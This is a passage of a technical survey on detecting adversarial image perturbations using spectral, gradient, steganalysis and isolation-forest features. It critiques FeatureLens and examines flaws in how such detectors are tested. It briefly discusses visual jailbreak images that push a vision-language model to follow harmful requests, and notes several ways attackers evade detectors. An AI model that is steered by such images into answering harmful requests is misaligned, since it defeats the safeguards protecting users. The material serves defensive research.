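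A second SpectralDefense method needs access to the target model because it takes Fourier transforms of the model's internal responses. Using the phases of these transforms, it reached an AUC of 0.922 on DeepFool images and 0.933 on Carlini-Wagner images.

So do Benford-Fourier coefficients, which have little to do with the image's spectrum despite their name. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients*, collect the responses $r_1, \dots, r_M$ in one layer of the network and compute

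$$|\hat a_n| = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-2\pi i n \log_{10}|r_m|}\right|$$

for $n$ from 1 to 16. Multiplying a response by 10 leaves its term unchanged, so the result depends on the responses' leading digits and not on their order of magnitude. If the responses follow a generalised Gaussian distribution, the coefficients depend only on its shape parameter. An SVM trained on the coefficients from all layers had AUCs between 0.969 and 0.996 on CIFAR-10, including 0.996 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Ma and colleagues also put clean images with added random noise in the harmless class, a useful check for any frequency-based detector, because one that has only learned to recognise noise would fail it.

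### Smaller budgets

*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) is the follow-up to SpectralDefense. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, combines two versions of PGD, FAB (which seeks a minimal change) and Square Attack. Its standard mode runs them in turn, passing an image to the next attack only if the previous one failed.

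The detector is again supervised. It applies a random forest to the Fourier magnitudes of each colour channel. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees that, unlike an isolation forest, learns from labelled examples. For CIFAR-10, Lorenz and colleagues drew 1,500 samples per attack and trained on 80% of them.

They report a detection accuracy of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet at $\epsilon = 8/255$. These figures are true-positive rates. The false-positive rates follow from the F1 scores that they also report, where

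$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

and $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the attacks caught, the clean images flagged and the attacks missed. Suppose that the test contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10 the detector missed nothing and had an F1 score of 0.982, so $0.982 = 2/(2 + \mathrm{FPR})$ and the false-positive rate is about 4%. On ImageNet the same calculation gives 29%.

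The table shows the results for smaller budgets. "Fooled" is the share of images on which the attack succeeded, and the second column gives the rise at the highest frequency in the toy row.

| $\epsilon$ | Toy rise | CIFAR-10: fooled | Caught | Clean flagged | ImageNet: fooled | Caught | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 61% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 100% | 99.3% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 15% | 100% | 99.7% | 13% | 100% | 91.3% | 45% |
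| 2/255 | 4% | 93.1% | 94.7% | 28% | 100% | 72.0% | 67% |
| 1/255 | 1% | 49.6% | 77.3% | 41% | 99.9% | 56.3% | 55% |

At 1/255 on ImageNet, the detector flags clean and attacked images at almost the same rate, but the attack still fools the classifier 99.9% of the time. An attacker on ImageNet can therefore use a budget that makes this detector useless with almost no drop in success rate. On CIFAR-10, half of the attacks fail at the smaller budget.

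The headline result probably also reflects PGD more than the other attacks, since PGD alone would fool an undefended network on nearly every image and leave few for the others. Lorenz and colleagues ran each attack separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with logistic regression as the detector. The F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.91 for the two versions of PGD, but 0.60 for FAB and 0.64 for Square Attack, both below the 0.67 that flagging every image would score on a balanced test.

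### Low-ranked principal components

An earlier detector used principal component analysis, which is closely related to the Fourier spectrum, and needed no attack examples to fit. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies most and ranks them by variance. If the toy row wrapped around at its ends, its principal components would be exactly the Fourier waves, and the lowest-ranked would be the ones with the highest frequencies.

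In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) computed the principal components of clean training images and divided each coefficient of an incoming image by its standard deviation over those clean images. This whitening step magnifies changes in directions where clean images hardly vary. They used only the variance of the low-ranked coefficients as a feature, starting at the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10 and the 700th of 784 on MNIST. The AUC for FGSM was 1.00 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. For an iterative attack, it was 1.00 on MNIST, 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.924 on Tiny-ImageNet.

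Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the MNIST test with their own attack, found the same signal and traced it to the images' blank borders. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a 28-by-28 grid, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 components lie mostly on those pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. Any change to the border becomes enormous when divided by these components' tiny standard deviations. This also explains why every FGSM image on MNIST in the original paper lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

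On CIFAR, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images, and concluded that the detector works only on MNIST. The border explanation is convincing for MNIST, but the disagreement on CIFAR is probably due more to the size of the attacks. In a related experiment with the same step size, Hendrycks and Gimpel report that their iterative attack moved CIFAR-10 images by an average $L_2$ distance of 0.43, or about two brightness levels per value. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed only 0.17 on an undefended CIFAR network, which is less than one level per value and about a sixth of the energy. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough. SpectralDefense shows the same pattern on CIFAR-10, with excellent results on FGSM and PGD but poor results on the Carlini-Wagner attack.

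### Where the energy of a perturbation lies

Real adversarial perturbations follow the target model's gradient rather than being random, and researchers disagree about which frequencies they occupy. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) cites evidence for middle and high frequencies. Harder and colleagues call attacks a mid-frequency issue, and *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) also places the standard attacks in the middle band.

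The SpectralDefense result may come from a misreading of the frequency order. Harder and colleagues trained detectors on one quarter of the frequency indices at a time. For BIM, the AUC was 0.538 on indices 0 to 8, 0.980 on 8 to 16, 0.985 on 16 to 24 and 0.590 on 24 to 32. They read the first quarter as the lowest frequencies and the last as the highest. But their formula describes the usual output of a Fourier transform, in which the frequency rises up to index 16 and then falls, so that index 31 has the same frequency as index 1. If they kept that order, the two successful quarters contain the highest frequencies, as the toy model would predict for CIFAR-10.

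Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the frequencies that matter most in an adversarial perturbation depend on the dataset. They measured which frequencies of a PGD perturbation affect the model's output most. On ordinarily trained models, these were the higher frequencies for CIFAR-10 and low to middle ones for Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. The pattern was the same with a different network design and with $L_2$ attacks. It also held when they shrank the larger images, so image size alone doesn't explain it.

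In a separate experiment, Maiya and colleagues trained models on images from which they had removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny-ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. This suggests that models for larger photographs rely more on low frequencies, so an attacker can do the most damage by changing those frequencies.

Later work mostly agrees, but *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the perturbation's frequencies depend on the model's bias towards certain frequencies as well as on the dataset. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that 20-step PGD perturbations emphasised high frequencies less for an ordinary ImageNet model than for its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

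FGSM and $L_\infty$ PGD keep only the sign of the gradient, and Maiya and colleagues note that this moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies. For example, if neighbouring gradient values are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, their signs have a correlation of only 0.71. Some of what a Fourier detector picks up therefore comes from the sign step, which attacks such as Carlini-Wagner don't use.

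Attacks can succeed without high frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted PGD against vision-language models to one part of the spectrum at a time. PGD succeeded 79% of the time with low frequencies and 82% with high ones. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that works through an image generator's compressed representation. Its perturbations are concentrated near zero frequency, although it was not designed to evade a detector.

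The toy perturbation raises the high band's share of power from 0.94% to 1.44%. If all its energy lay in the lowest quarter of frequencies instead, the high band's share would fall to 0.93%, and the lowest quarter's share would rise only from 96.06% to 96.13%. Adding low and middle bands to the feature vector makes sense for ImageNet-like photographs, but the extra features can't help much against a perturbation in the frequencies where the photograph already has nearly all of its power.

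## Gradient magnitudes and combined feature vectors

High-frequency Fourier magnitudes measure fine variation over a whole image, while image gradients measure it locally, as the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. A perturbation that brightens one pixel and darkens the next increases these differences, most visibly in smooth areas such as sky.

### Image gradients and loss gradients

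Attackers use the loss gradient $\nabla_x J$, which describes how the target model's loss responds to each pixel value, so computing it requires the model. Detectors use the image gradient, which is the change in brightness across and down the image at each pixel and can be computed from the image alone. In a clear blue sky, the image gradient is close to zero, but the loss gradient may be large. FGSM adds the signs of the loss gradient to the image, which changes the image gradient wherever the signs at neighbouring pixels differ.

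The usual way to estimate the image gradient is with a pair of Sobel filters:

$$K_x = \begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad K_y = \begin{pmatrix}-1&-2&-1\\0&0&0\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A program places each filter over a pixel and its eight neighbours, multiplies the numbers that coincide and adds up the products. This gives a horizontal change $G_x$ and a vertical change $G_y$, which combine into a magnitude and a direction:

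$$|G| = \sqrt{G_x^2+G_y^2} \qquad \theta = \mathrm{atan2}(G_y, G_x)$$

If all nine pixels have brightness 100, $G_x$ and $G_y$ are both zero. Suppose an attack changes the three rows to [108, 92, 108], [92, 108, 108] and [108, 92, 92]. Then $G_x = 16$, $G_y = -16$ and the magnitude is about 22.6, although each pixel's brightness changed by only eight levels.

A detector condenses the magnitudes and directions into a few features. The mean magnitude rises with texture. The standard deviation is high when a few strong edges stand out from a smooth background. Entropy, computed from a histogram of the magnitudes, is low when most pixels have nearly the same magnitude. An orientation histogram gives the share of pixels whose gradient points in each direction. For a photograph of a building, it peaks at the directions of the walls and floors, while a random perturbation spreads the directions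 more evenly.

### Neighbour differences in the toy row

In the toy row, pixels have standard deviation $\sigma = 0.25$ and neighbours have correlation $\rho = 0.95$. The average squared difference between neighbours is

$$E[(x_{i+1}-x_i)^2] = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The perturbation's signs are independent, so it adds $2\epsilon^2$. The relative rise is

$$\frac{2\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)} = \frac{\epsilon^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho} = 1.57\% \times 20 \approx 31\%$$

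Taking differences removes 95% of the photograph's variance but none of the perturbation's, which explains the factor of 20. The typical size of an unsquared difference rises by 15%, from about 20 to 23 brightness levels.

The rise is smaller if neighbouring signs agree more often than not. A smooth loss gradient gives a correlation of 0.71, which reduces the rise from 31% to about 9%.

The shape of the distribution changes too. In a photograph, most neighbouring pixels lie on the same surface and differ very little, while a few lie on either side of an edge and differ a lot. Suppose the differences therefore have an excess kurtosis of 10. Independent variables add their fourth cumulants (excess kurtosis times squared variance), and the perturbation's differences contribute $-4\epsilon^4$. With $r = 0.315$ for the relative rise in variance, this is $-r^2$ times the squared variance of the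 clean differences, so the new excess kurtosis is

$$\frac{10 - r^2}{(1+r)^2} = \frac{9.90}{1.73} \approx 5.7$$

This is a fall of 43%, compared with about 3% for the excess kurtosis of the pixel values. The perturbation moves many of the near-zero differences away from zero. On a flat surface, every difference was zero before the perturbation. Afterwards, a quarter are +16 levels, a quarter are −16 and half are still zero, so their entropy rises from 0 to 1.04.

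As with Fourier magnitudes, ordinary texture can hide this rise, since a neighbour correlation of 0.92 makes squared differences 60% larger without any attack. A second feature, the average squared difference between pixels two places apart, helps here too. Its ratio to the average squared difference between neighbours is 1.95 for the smoother clean row, 1.92 for the more textured clean row and 1.72 for the attacked row. The basic reason for combining features is that ordinary variation and an attack may raise the same feature but change its relation to other features in different ways.

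*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* includes a small check on the toy model, using one photograph of peppers at a budget of 16/255. The toy model predicts that squared differences rise to 2.3 times their clean value at this budget. With the simplest gradient operator, the detector's ratio of gradient energy to pixel energy rose to 4.1 times its clean value for FGSM and 1.9 times for PGD. The PGD value is lower because PGD leaves some pixels short of the full budget. Adding a smooth wave with the same maximum change left the ratio within 1% of its clean value, so this kind of detector misses low-frequency attacks, as does one that measures high-frequency Fourier magnitudes.

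### Filters from steganalysis

Researchers in steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images, have worked on a similar problem for decades. Hiding a message slightly changes many pixels, and analysts look for places where this has disrupted the usual relations between neighbouring pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial examples as a sort of "accidental steganography".

An early method in this field predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, adapted it to attacks. The prediction is

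$$\hat{x} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{sum of the 4 adjacent pixels}) - \tfrac{1}{4}(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal pixels})$$

and the detector averages the differences $x - \hat{x}$, with more weight on smooth neighbourhoods, where prediction is easier.

The toy model, extended to two dimensions, shows how much the choice of filter matters. The correlation between two pixels is now 0.95 raised to the power of their horizontal plus vertical distance. The table gives the factor by which each filter's average squared response grows.

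| Filter | After an attack at 8/255 | With correlation 0.92 and no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (pixel variance) | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Sobel | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| Difference between neighbours | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| Prediction from eight neighbours | 14.5 | 2.6 |

Sobel filters are surprisingly weak at detecting adversarial images. They compare pixels two places apart and average over three rows or columns. This suppresses noise, which helps them find edges, but the adversarial perturbation is mostly noise. A detector should therefore also use a plain pixel difference or a prediction error alongside the Sobel features.

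The prediction filter responds far more to the attack than to the extra texture, but only when the attack's budget is large enough. At 2/255, the factor by which the attack raises the filter's response falls from 14.5 to 1.8, which is less than the effect of the texture. Independent camera noise with a standard deviation of two levels would raise the response by the same amount.

Schöttle and colleagues tested their detector on MNIST digits. They set the threshold at the detector's highest value on 50,000 clean training images and had no false alarms on the test images. Like an isolation forest, the detector can be fitted without attack examples. Against PGD on an ordinary classifier, it caught no attacks at a budget of 0.05, 52.9% at 0.10 and 98.2% at 0.15. On an adversarially trained classifier, it caught only 4.7% at 0.30 and 84.8% at 0.40, apparently because those perturbations change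 neighbouring pixels more uniformly. Overall accuracy still stayed at 96% or more at every budget up to 0.5 when the two were combined, because the robust classifier resisted smaller perturbations and the detector caught larger ones. However, MNIST is an easy case because its plain black background makes most pixels perfectly predictable.

In *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) switched to ImageNet and much longer feature vectors. One set, SPAM, takes differences between adjacent pixels in eight directions and records how often each difference follows each pair of preceding differences. It keeps only differences from −3 to 3, which gives $7^3 = 343$ frequencies per direction. Averaging these over the horizontal and vertical directions, and separately over the diagonal ones, leaves 686 features. The other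 set, the Spatial Rich Model, uses 45 pixel predictors and has 34,671 features.

They trained a separate supervised detector for each attack, which gave these results:

| Attack | SPAM: caught | Clean flagged | Rich model: caught | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 94.3% | 5.1% | 97.9% | 2.4% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% | 14.5% | 94.9% | 5.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 67.8% | 30.4% | 90.9% | 11.9% |

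The FGSM result is much better than anything simple Fourier features have achieved on ImageNet at this budget. FGSM is also unusually regular, since it changes nearly every pixel by exactly two levels. Carlini-Wagner images are much harder to detect, and the false-positive rate was still 12% with tens of thousands of features. Liu and colleagues improved SPAM's detection by giving more weight to the pixels they estimated an attacker would change, which requires access to the target model. With this weighting, SPAM caught 83.0% of Carlini-Wagner images and flagged 19.8% of clean ones.

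They expected attackers to have trouble evading a detector that was not a neural network. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later showed that an attacker who knows the SPAM features can evade it. In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020), Bonnet, Furon and Bas tested more modern steganography and steganalysis tools and concluded that steganography helps the attacker more than steganalysis helps the defender.

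### Perturbations that follow edges

The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool tend to place their changes where a photograph already varies. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, applied a Sobel filter to images and their perturbations, and found that perturbation edges correlated more strongly with image edges for these two attacks than for others. Placing changes in these areas hides them from gradient features. A change of two levels alters a 60-level difference between neighbouring pixels by about 3%, but on a flat surface the same change would be the only variation.

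Krakover and colleagues also tested a simple wavelet-based noise estimate. Across four classifiers, its AUC was between 0.94 and 0.996 for FGSM at 8/255 but only 0.50 to 0.51 for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. Their own detector, which uses CLIP to compare an image with ten phrases such as "An image with corrupted pixels", did better on Carlini-Wagner images, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.86. However, the phrases were chosen partly by their performance on attacked validation images.

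### FeatureLens

FeatureLens, the supervised detector by Yang and colleagues, is the most developed recent example of a short combined feature vector. Its 51 features fall into four groups:

| Group | Number | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 39 | Mean, standard deviation and entropy from Sobel filters, plus a 36-bin orientation histogram |
| Frequency | 9 | Energy shares of three bands, two measures of high-frequency strength, and the spectrum's entropy, skewness, kurtosis and contrast |
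| Edge and texture | 2 | Edge density, and the mean response of Gabor filters, which detect stripes of a given width and direction |
| Distribution distance | 1 | Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from a set of normal images |

MMD normally compares two sets of samples. For a single feature vector $z$ and reference vectors $r_1, \dots, r_m$, its standard form is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = k(z,z) - \frac{2}{m}\sum_j k(z,r_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(r_i,r_j)$$

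where $k$ measures similarity. With a Gaussian similarity function only the middle term varies, so the feature is large when the image resembles few of the reference images. It is therefore a small anomaly score in its own right. Carlini and Wagner had found that an MMD test failed to distinguish their attacked images from clean ones on CIFAR, even with sets of 10,000 images. They compared whole sets and not single feature vectors, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it gives little reason to expect much from this feature on faint attacks.

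FeatureLens standardises all 51 numbers and passes them to one of three classifiers: an SVM, a neural network with two hidden layers, or XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors. An isolation forest fitted to the same features would pick one at random for each split, so about 70% of its splits would use the orientation histogram.

Yang and colleagues used 3,000 attacked and 3,000 normal images for each of FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Their fourth source was DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of attacked images. Yang and colleagues describe these images as naturally adversarial, but Chen, He and colleagues made them by attacking the classifier VGG19, as reported in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020). The typical (root-mean-square) change is 7.23 brightness levels, close to the maximum of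 8 under an 8/255 budget.

The table shows accuracy on the training attack ("same") and average accuracy on the others ("other"). The "other" average also includes a mixed test set containing all four attacks.

| Trained on | SVM: same | Other | Neural network: same | Other | XGBoost: same | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.80% | 97.58% | 99.60% | 93.15% | 99.75% | 92.43% |
| PGD | 98.10% | 97.29% | 99.40% | 95.18% | 99.85% | 94.72% |
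| Carlini-Wagner | 98.40% | 94.95% | 99.50% | 94.60% | 99.70% | 95.49% |
| DAmageNet | 98.16% | 97.91% | 99.62% | 93.77% | 99.50% | 98.08% |

By these accuracies, the SVM handles unseen attacks better than XGBoost, with an overall average of 96.9% against 95.2%. Yang and colleagues call XGBoost the best at this, and it does have the higher average AUC, 0.996 against 0.985. XGBoost ranks unfamiliar attacks above clean images more reliably, but the threshold it learned from one attack fits the others less well.

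The worst result shows the same problem. The neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner images was 86.17% accurate on DAmageNet, although its AUC was 0.992. If every error was a missed attack, it missed 28% of the attacks. A new threshold could fix most of these errors, which is encouraging for a detector whose threshold is set using only clean images.

A comparison method that examines the target model's internal activations was 98.1% to 98.9% accurate on familiar attacks but averaged about 85% on unfamiliar ones. FeatureLens's main advantage in these tests is therefore its performance on unfamiliar attacks.

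XGBoost relied heavily on spectral entropy, the middle band's share and one of the 36 orientation bins. There is no obvious reason why attacks on varied photographs would favour one direction, so this bin is worth investigating. Removing the supposedly unimportant features to leave 37 lowered performance by about 5%, which suggests that some of the removed features did matter.

FeatureLens's results on Carlini-Wagner images are hard to reconcile with other work. It reaches 99.7% accuracy with 51 features, while the rich model was wrong about one time in ten with 34,671, the wavelet estimate was no better than guessing, and SpectralDefense had an AUC of 0.561 on small images. A high confidence setting in the attack could have produced larger, more visible perturbations, but the main text doesn't give the settings, so it is unclear how much of the difference this explains. The attacked files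 may also have differed from the clean ones in some way unrelated to the attack.

The test on jailbreak images adds to the puzzle. These images make a vision-language model follow harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, developed the attack with full access to the model, although FeatureLens's description calls it black-box. Yang and colleagues paired 500 clean ImageNet images with 500 attacked ones at each budget:

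| Budget | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 86.82% | 0.930 |
| 32/255 | 92.41% | 0.958 |
| 64/255 | 94.83% | 0.970 |
| No limit | 98.20% | 0.987 |

The steady improvement with perturbation size is expected of image statistics. Strangely, though, a 16/255 perturbation is much harder to detect than Carlini-Wagner's, which is normally far smaller. On a balanced test, 86.8% accuracy also means the miss rate and the false-positive rate average about 13%, which is too high for most services.

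In all of these experiments, the attackers are unaware of the detector. The main text reports no adaptive attack, so the results don't measure how well FeatureLens would perform against someone who knows its features.

### The two theorems

Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that clean and attacked images are separable. Let $\phi(x)$ be the feature vector of a clean image and $\phi(x')$ that of its attacked copy. Their first theorem states that

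$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|^2 \ge \delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2$$

where $\delta_1$ is the change in high-frequency energy and $\delta_2$ the change in gradient entropy. This is true by definition, because the squared distance is the sum of the squared changes in all the features, including these two. It holds equally for two unrelated clean photographs. It doesn't establish that an attack makes either change large, and if both are zero it only says that a squared distance cannot be negative.

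The second theorem states that if the distance between the two vectors exceeds the variation within a class, then some linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top\phi(x) + b$ gives them opposite signs. The proof chooses

$$w = \phi(x')-\phi(x) \qquad b = -w^\top\phi(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$$

Substituting these values gives $f(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$ and $f(x') = +\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$, so the signs are opposite. But both $w$ and $b$ depend on the clean image and its attacked copy. A detector receives one image at a time, without its counterpart, and must use the same rule for every image.

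The toy model gives a counterexample to the broader claim. Suppose the only feature is the average squared neighbour difference, scaled so that a smooth photograph scores 1.00 and a more textured one 1.60. The attack adds 0.31 to each score. A threshold of 1.16 separates the smooth photograph from its attacked copy but wrongly flags the clean textured photograph, while a threshold of 1.76 separates the textured pair but misses the attack on the smooth photograph. No single threshold works for both pairs, because the clean textured photograph scores higher than the attacked smooth one.

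The proof never uses the condition about variation within a class. If every attack moved an image further than the greatest distance between any two clean images, no attacked image could coincide with a clean one. Even then, a linear classifier might fail, because attacks could move different images in opposite directions. An isolation forest could handle that case better, since it can flag unusual values on both sides of the clean range. For faint perturbations, however, the evidence suggests that attacks don't move images that far.

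### Processing clean and attacked images alike

A test may overstate a detector's performance if clean and attacked images have gone through different software. For example, an attack program might shrink a JPEG photograph, perturb it and save it as a lossless PNG. If the clean images are still the original JPEGs, a detector can separate the two groups by size or compression.

Resizing alone can look like an attack. If a program halves the length of the toy row by averaging each pair of pixels, the average squared difference between neighbours rises by 44%, compared with 31% for an 8/255 perturbation. The difference rises with resizing because neighbouring pixels in the smaller image represent points further apart in the scene.

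This problem has affected detectors of AI-generated images. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied a popular dataset in which the real photographs were JPEGs and the generated images were uncompressed. A detector trained on this dataset labelled 80.5% of a separate set of real, uncompressed photographs as real. After JPEG compression, the share rose to 94.8% at quality 95 (out of 100) and 100% at quality 60. The photographs had no generator traces that compression could remove, so the detector was treating compression itself as evidence that an image was real. It had also learned from image size. Removing both biases from the training data raised accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points for two types of detector.

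A detector that isn't trained on labelled examples can't learn such a shortcut, but its features may still respond to file processing. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) found that saving every image again as a JPEG of quality 95 changed such detectors' overall AUCs by only about 0.01. Changing how the images were resized and cropped had a much larger effect, lowering one detector's AUC on images from one generator from 0.911 to 0.528. An isolation forest has the same weakness, because it flags whatever differs from the images used to fit it.

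Steganalysts call the problem cover-source mismatch (CSM), where a "cover" is an image with no hidden message. *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis* (2022) reports that earlier studies found the mismatch comes much more from differences in image noise than from what the images show, and that the main cause is the processing pipeline. *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (2026) tries to reduce the mismatch by estimating how the incoming images were processed.

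The mismatch can easily arise in an adversarial test that uses DAmageNet, for which Chen and colleagues cropped ImageNet photographs and resized them to 224 by 224 pixels. Anyone who compares the collection with ordinary ImageNet files therefore has to crop and resize those files in the same way. FeatureLens's main text doesn't describe resizing or file formats, so a difference in processing could partly explain its near-perfect results.

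A fair test treats both groups identically apart from the perturbation:

1. Decode, crop and resize every image with the same code.
2. Attack a copy of each resized image, and keep the unattacked version as its clean counterpart.
3. Round both versions to whole brightness levels, save them in the same format with the same settings, and load them again.
4. Check that the saved attack still fools the target model.
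5. Run some new clean images through the attack program with a budget of zero, and count how many the detector flags.

Rounding matters most for faint attacks. Many attack programs produce fractional brightness levels, which an ordinary image file can't store. Bonnet and colleagues note that rounding can destroy part of a weak perturbation, so that the saved image no longer fools the model. A test that skips rounding may therefore count detections of attacks that would fail once saved as ordinary files. The zero-budget run checks the rest of the pipeline. If the detector flags images from this run more often than other clean images, it is responding to the processing.

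## Fitting an isolation forest to clean images

An isolation forest needs only clean images, whereas Yang and colleagues had to supply thousands of attacked images for FeatureLens to learn which of its 51 features mattered. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) introduced the isolation forest as a general method for finding unusual records in large tables. The forest splits the data at random, which tends to separate unusual points early because they are few and different from the rest. For an attack detector, the builder computes feature vectors for a large set of clean images and grows the forest from them.

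### The algorithm and its score

Each tree grows as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of the feature vectors, usually 256.
2. Pick one feature at random from those that still vary within the group.
3. Pick a split value at random between that feature's smallest and largest values in the group.
4. Divide the group into vectors at or below the split value and vectors above it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on each part until it holds a single vector or only identical ones, or until the path reaches a depth limit. For 256 vectors the usual limit is $\log_2 256 = 8$ splits.

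Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* that an isolation forest picks the feature and value for each split at random, whereas a random forest chooses those that best separate labelled classes.

To score a new image, the detector sends its feature vector down every tree and counts the splits $h$ on the way to a leaf, a group that the tree didn't divide any further. If the depth limit left $m$ vectors together in that leaf, the detector adds $c(m)$, the number of extra splits it would expect to need to separate them. It then averages over the trees and computes

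$$s = 2^{-E(h)/c(n)} \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the subsample size and $H(k) = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k$. The constant $c(n)$ is the average path length in a tree of $n$ points when a split is equally likely to fall in any of the gaps between neighbouring values.

For $n = 256$, $H(255)$ is about 6.12, so $c$ is about 10.2. An image with an average path of 10.2 scores 0.5, and one with an average path of 5 scores $2^{-5/10.2}$, or about 0.71. The highest possible score is about 0.93, for an image that every tree separates at the first split. A score of 0.5 indicates an ordinary path length, and there is no special reason to use it as a threshold.

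### A tree grown by hand

Suppose a subsample contains five clean photographs, each with invented values for two features. The first is the typical difference between neighbouring pixels, in brightness levels, and the second is the share of Fourier energy in the high-frequency band.

| Photograph | Neighbour difference | High-band share |
|---|---|---|
| A, portrait | 12 | 0.6% |
| B, street | 14 | 0.9% |
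| C, landscape | 15 | 0.7% |
| D, foliage | 18 | 1.0% |
| E, grainy night scene | 30 | 2.4% |

The first random draw picks the neighbour difference, which runs from 12 to 30, and a split value of 22. This leaves E alone after one split. The next draw picks the high-band share and a split value of 0.8%, which separates A and C from B and D. A split at a neighbour difference of 13 then separates A from C, and a split at a high-band share of 0.95% separates B from D. These four photographs each have a path of three splits. Since $c(5)$ is about 2.57, E scores 0.76 in this tree and the others score 0.44.

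E was likely to have a short path. A first split on neighbour difference separates E if it falls between 18 and 30 (probability 12/18), and a first split on high-band share separates E if it falls between 1.0% and 2.4% (probability 1.4/1.8). On average, 72% of trees grown from these five photographs separate E at the first split.

The tree then scores two new images. One is an attacked copy of D, with a neighbour difference of 21 and a high-band share of 1.5%. It follows D's path and scores 0.44. The other is a clean night scene, with a neighbour difference of 28 and a high-band share of 2.2%. It lands in E's leaf and scores 0.76, so this tree ranks the clean image as more unusual than the attacked one. Few other trees would treat the attacked copy differently, since the first split groups it with E in only 22% of them.

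### Beyond the range of the clean images

Every split value lies between two values from clean images. Once a feature exceeds the largest clean value, raising it further can't change the image's path through any tree. The forest therefore gives an image far outside the clean range the same score as one just outside it.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived an exact formula that shows this. For a single feature with sorted training values $x_1 < \dots < x_n$, and trees grown on all of them without a depth limit, the expected path length is

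$$E(h) = \sum_{k \neq i} \frac{g_k}{|x_k - x_i|}$$

for the training value $x_i$, where $g_k$ is the gap between $x_k$ and the next training value in the direction of $x_i$. For photograph E's neighbour difference of 30, this gives 12/12 + 3/15 + 1/16 + 2/18, or about 1.37.

A new value between two training values gets a path length on the straight line between theirs. A new value outside the range gets the path length of the nearest end. For the five neighbour differences above, the results are:

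| Neighbour difference | Expected path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (photograph D) | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 1.98 | 0.59 |
| 30 (photograph E) | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 31 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 120 | 1.37 | 0.69 |

To let images like E through, an operator has to set the threshold above 0.69, which also lets through every image that is merely more extreme on this feature. With 256 evenly spaced clean values, the score is about 0.48 in the middle and can't exceed 0.66 at the ends. An attacked image stands out more if it lies beyond the clean range on several features, because more of the random splits then shorten its path.

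The original isolation forest paper reported that the method also works well when the training data contain no anomalies. Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam, in *Anomaly Detection Forest*, argue that it is weaker in that case. All the leaves near the root then come from rare normal points, so new normal points of the same kind get high anomaly scores. An anomaly gets a high score only if some training point was extreme in the same way.

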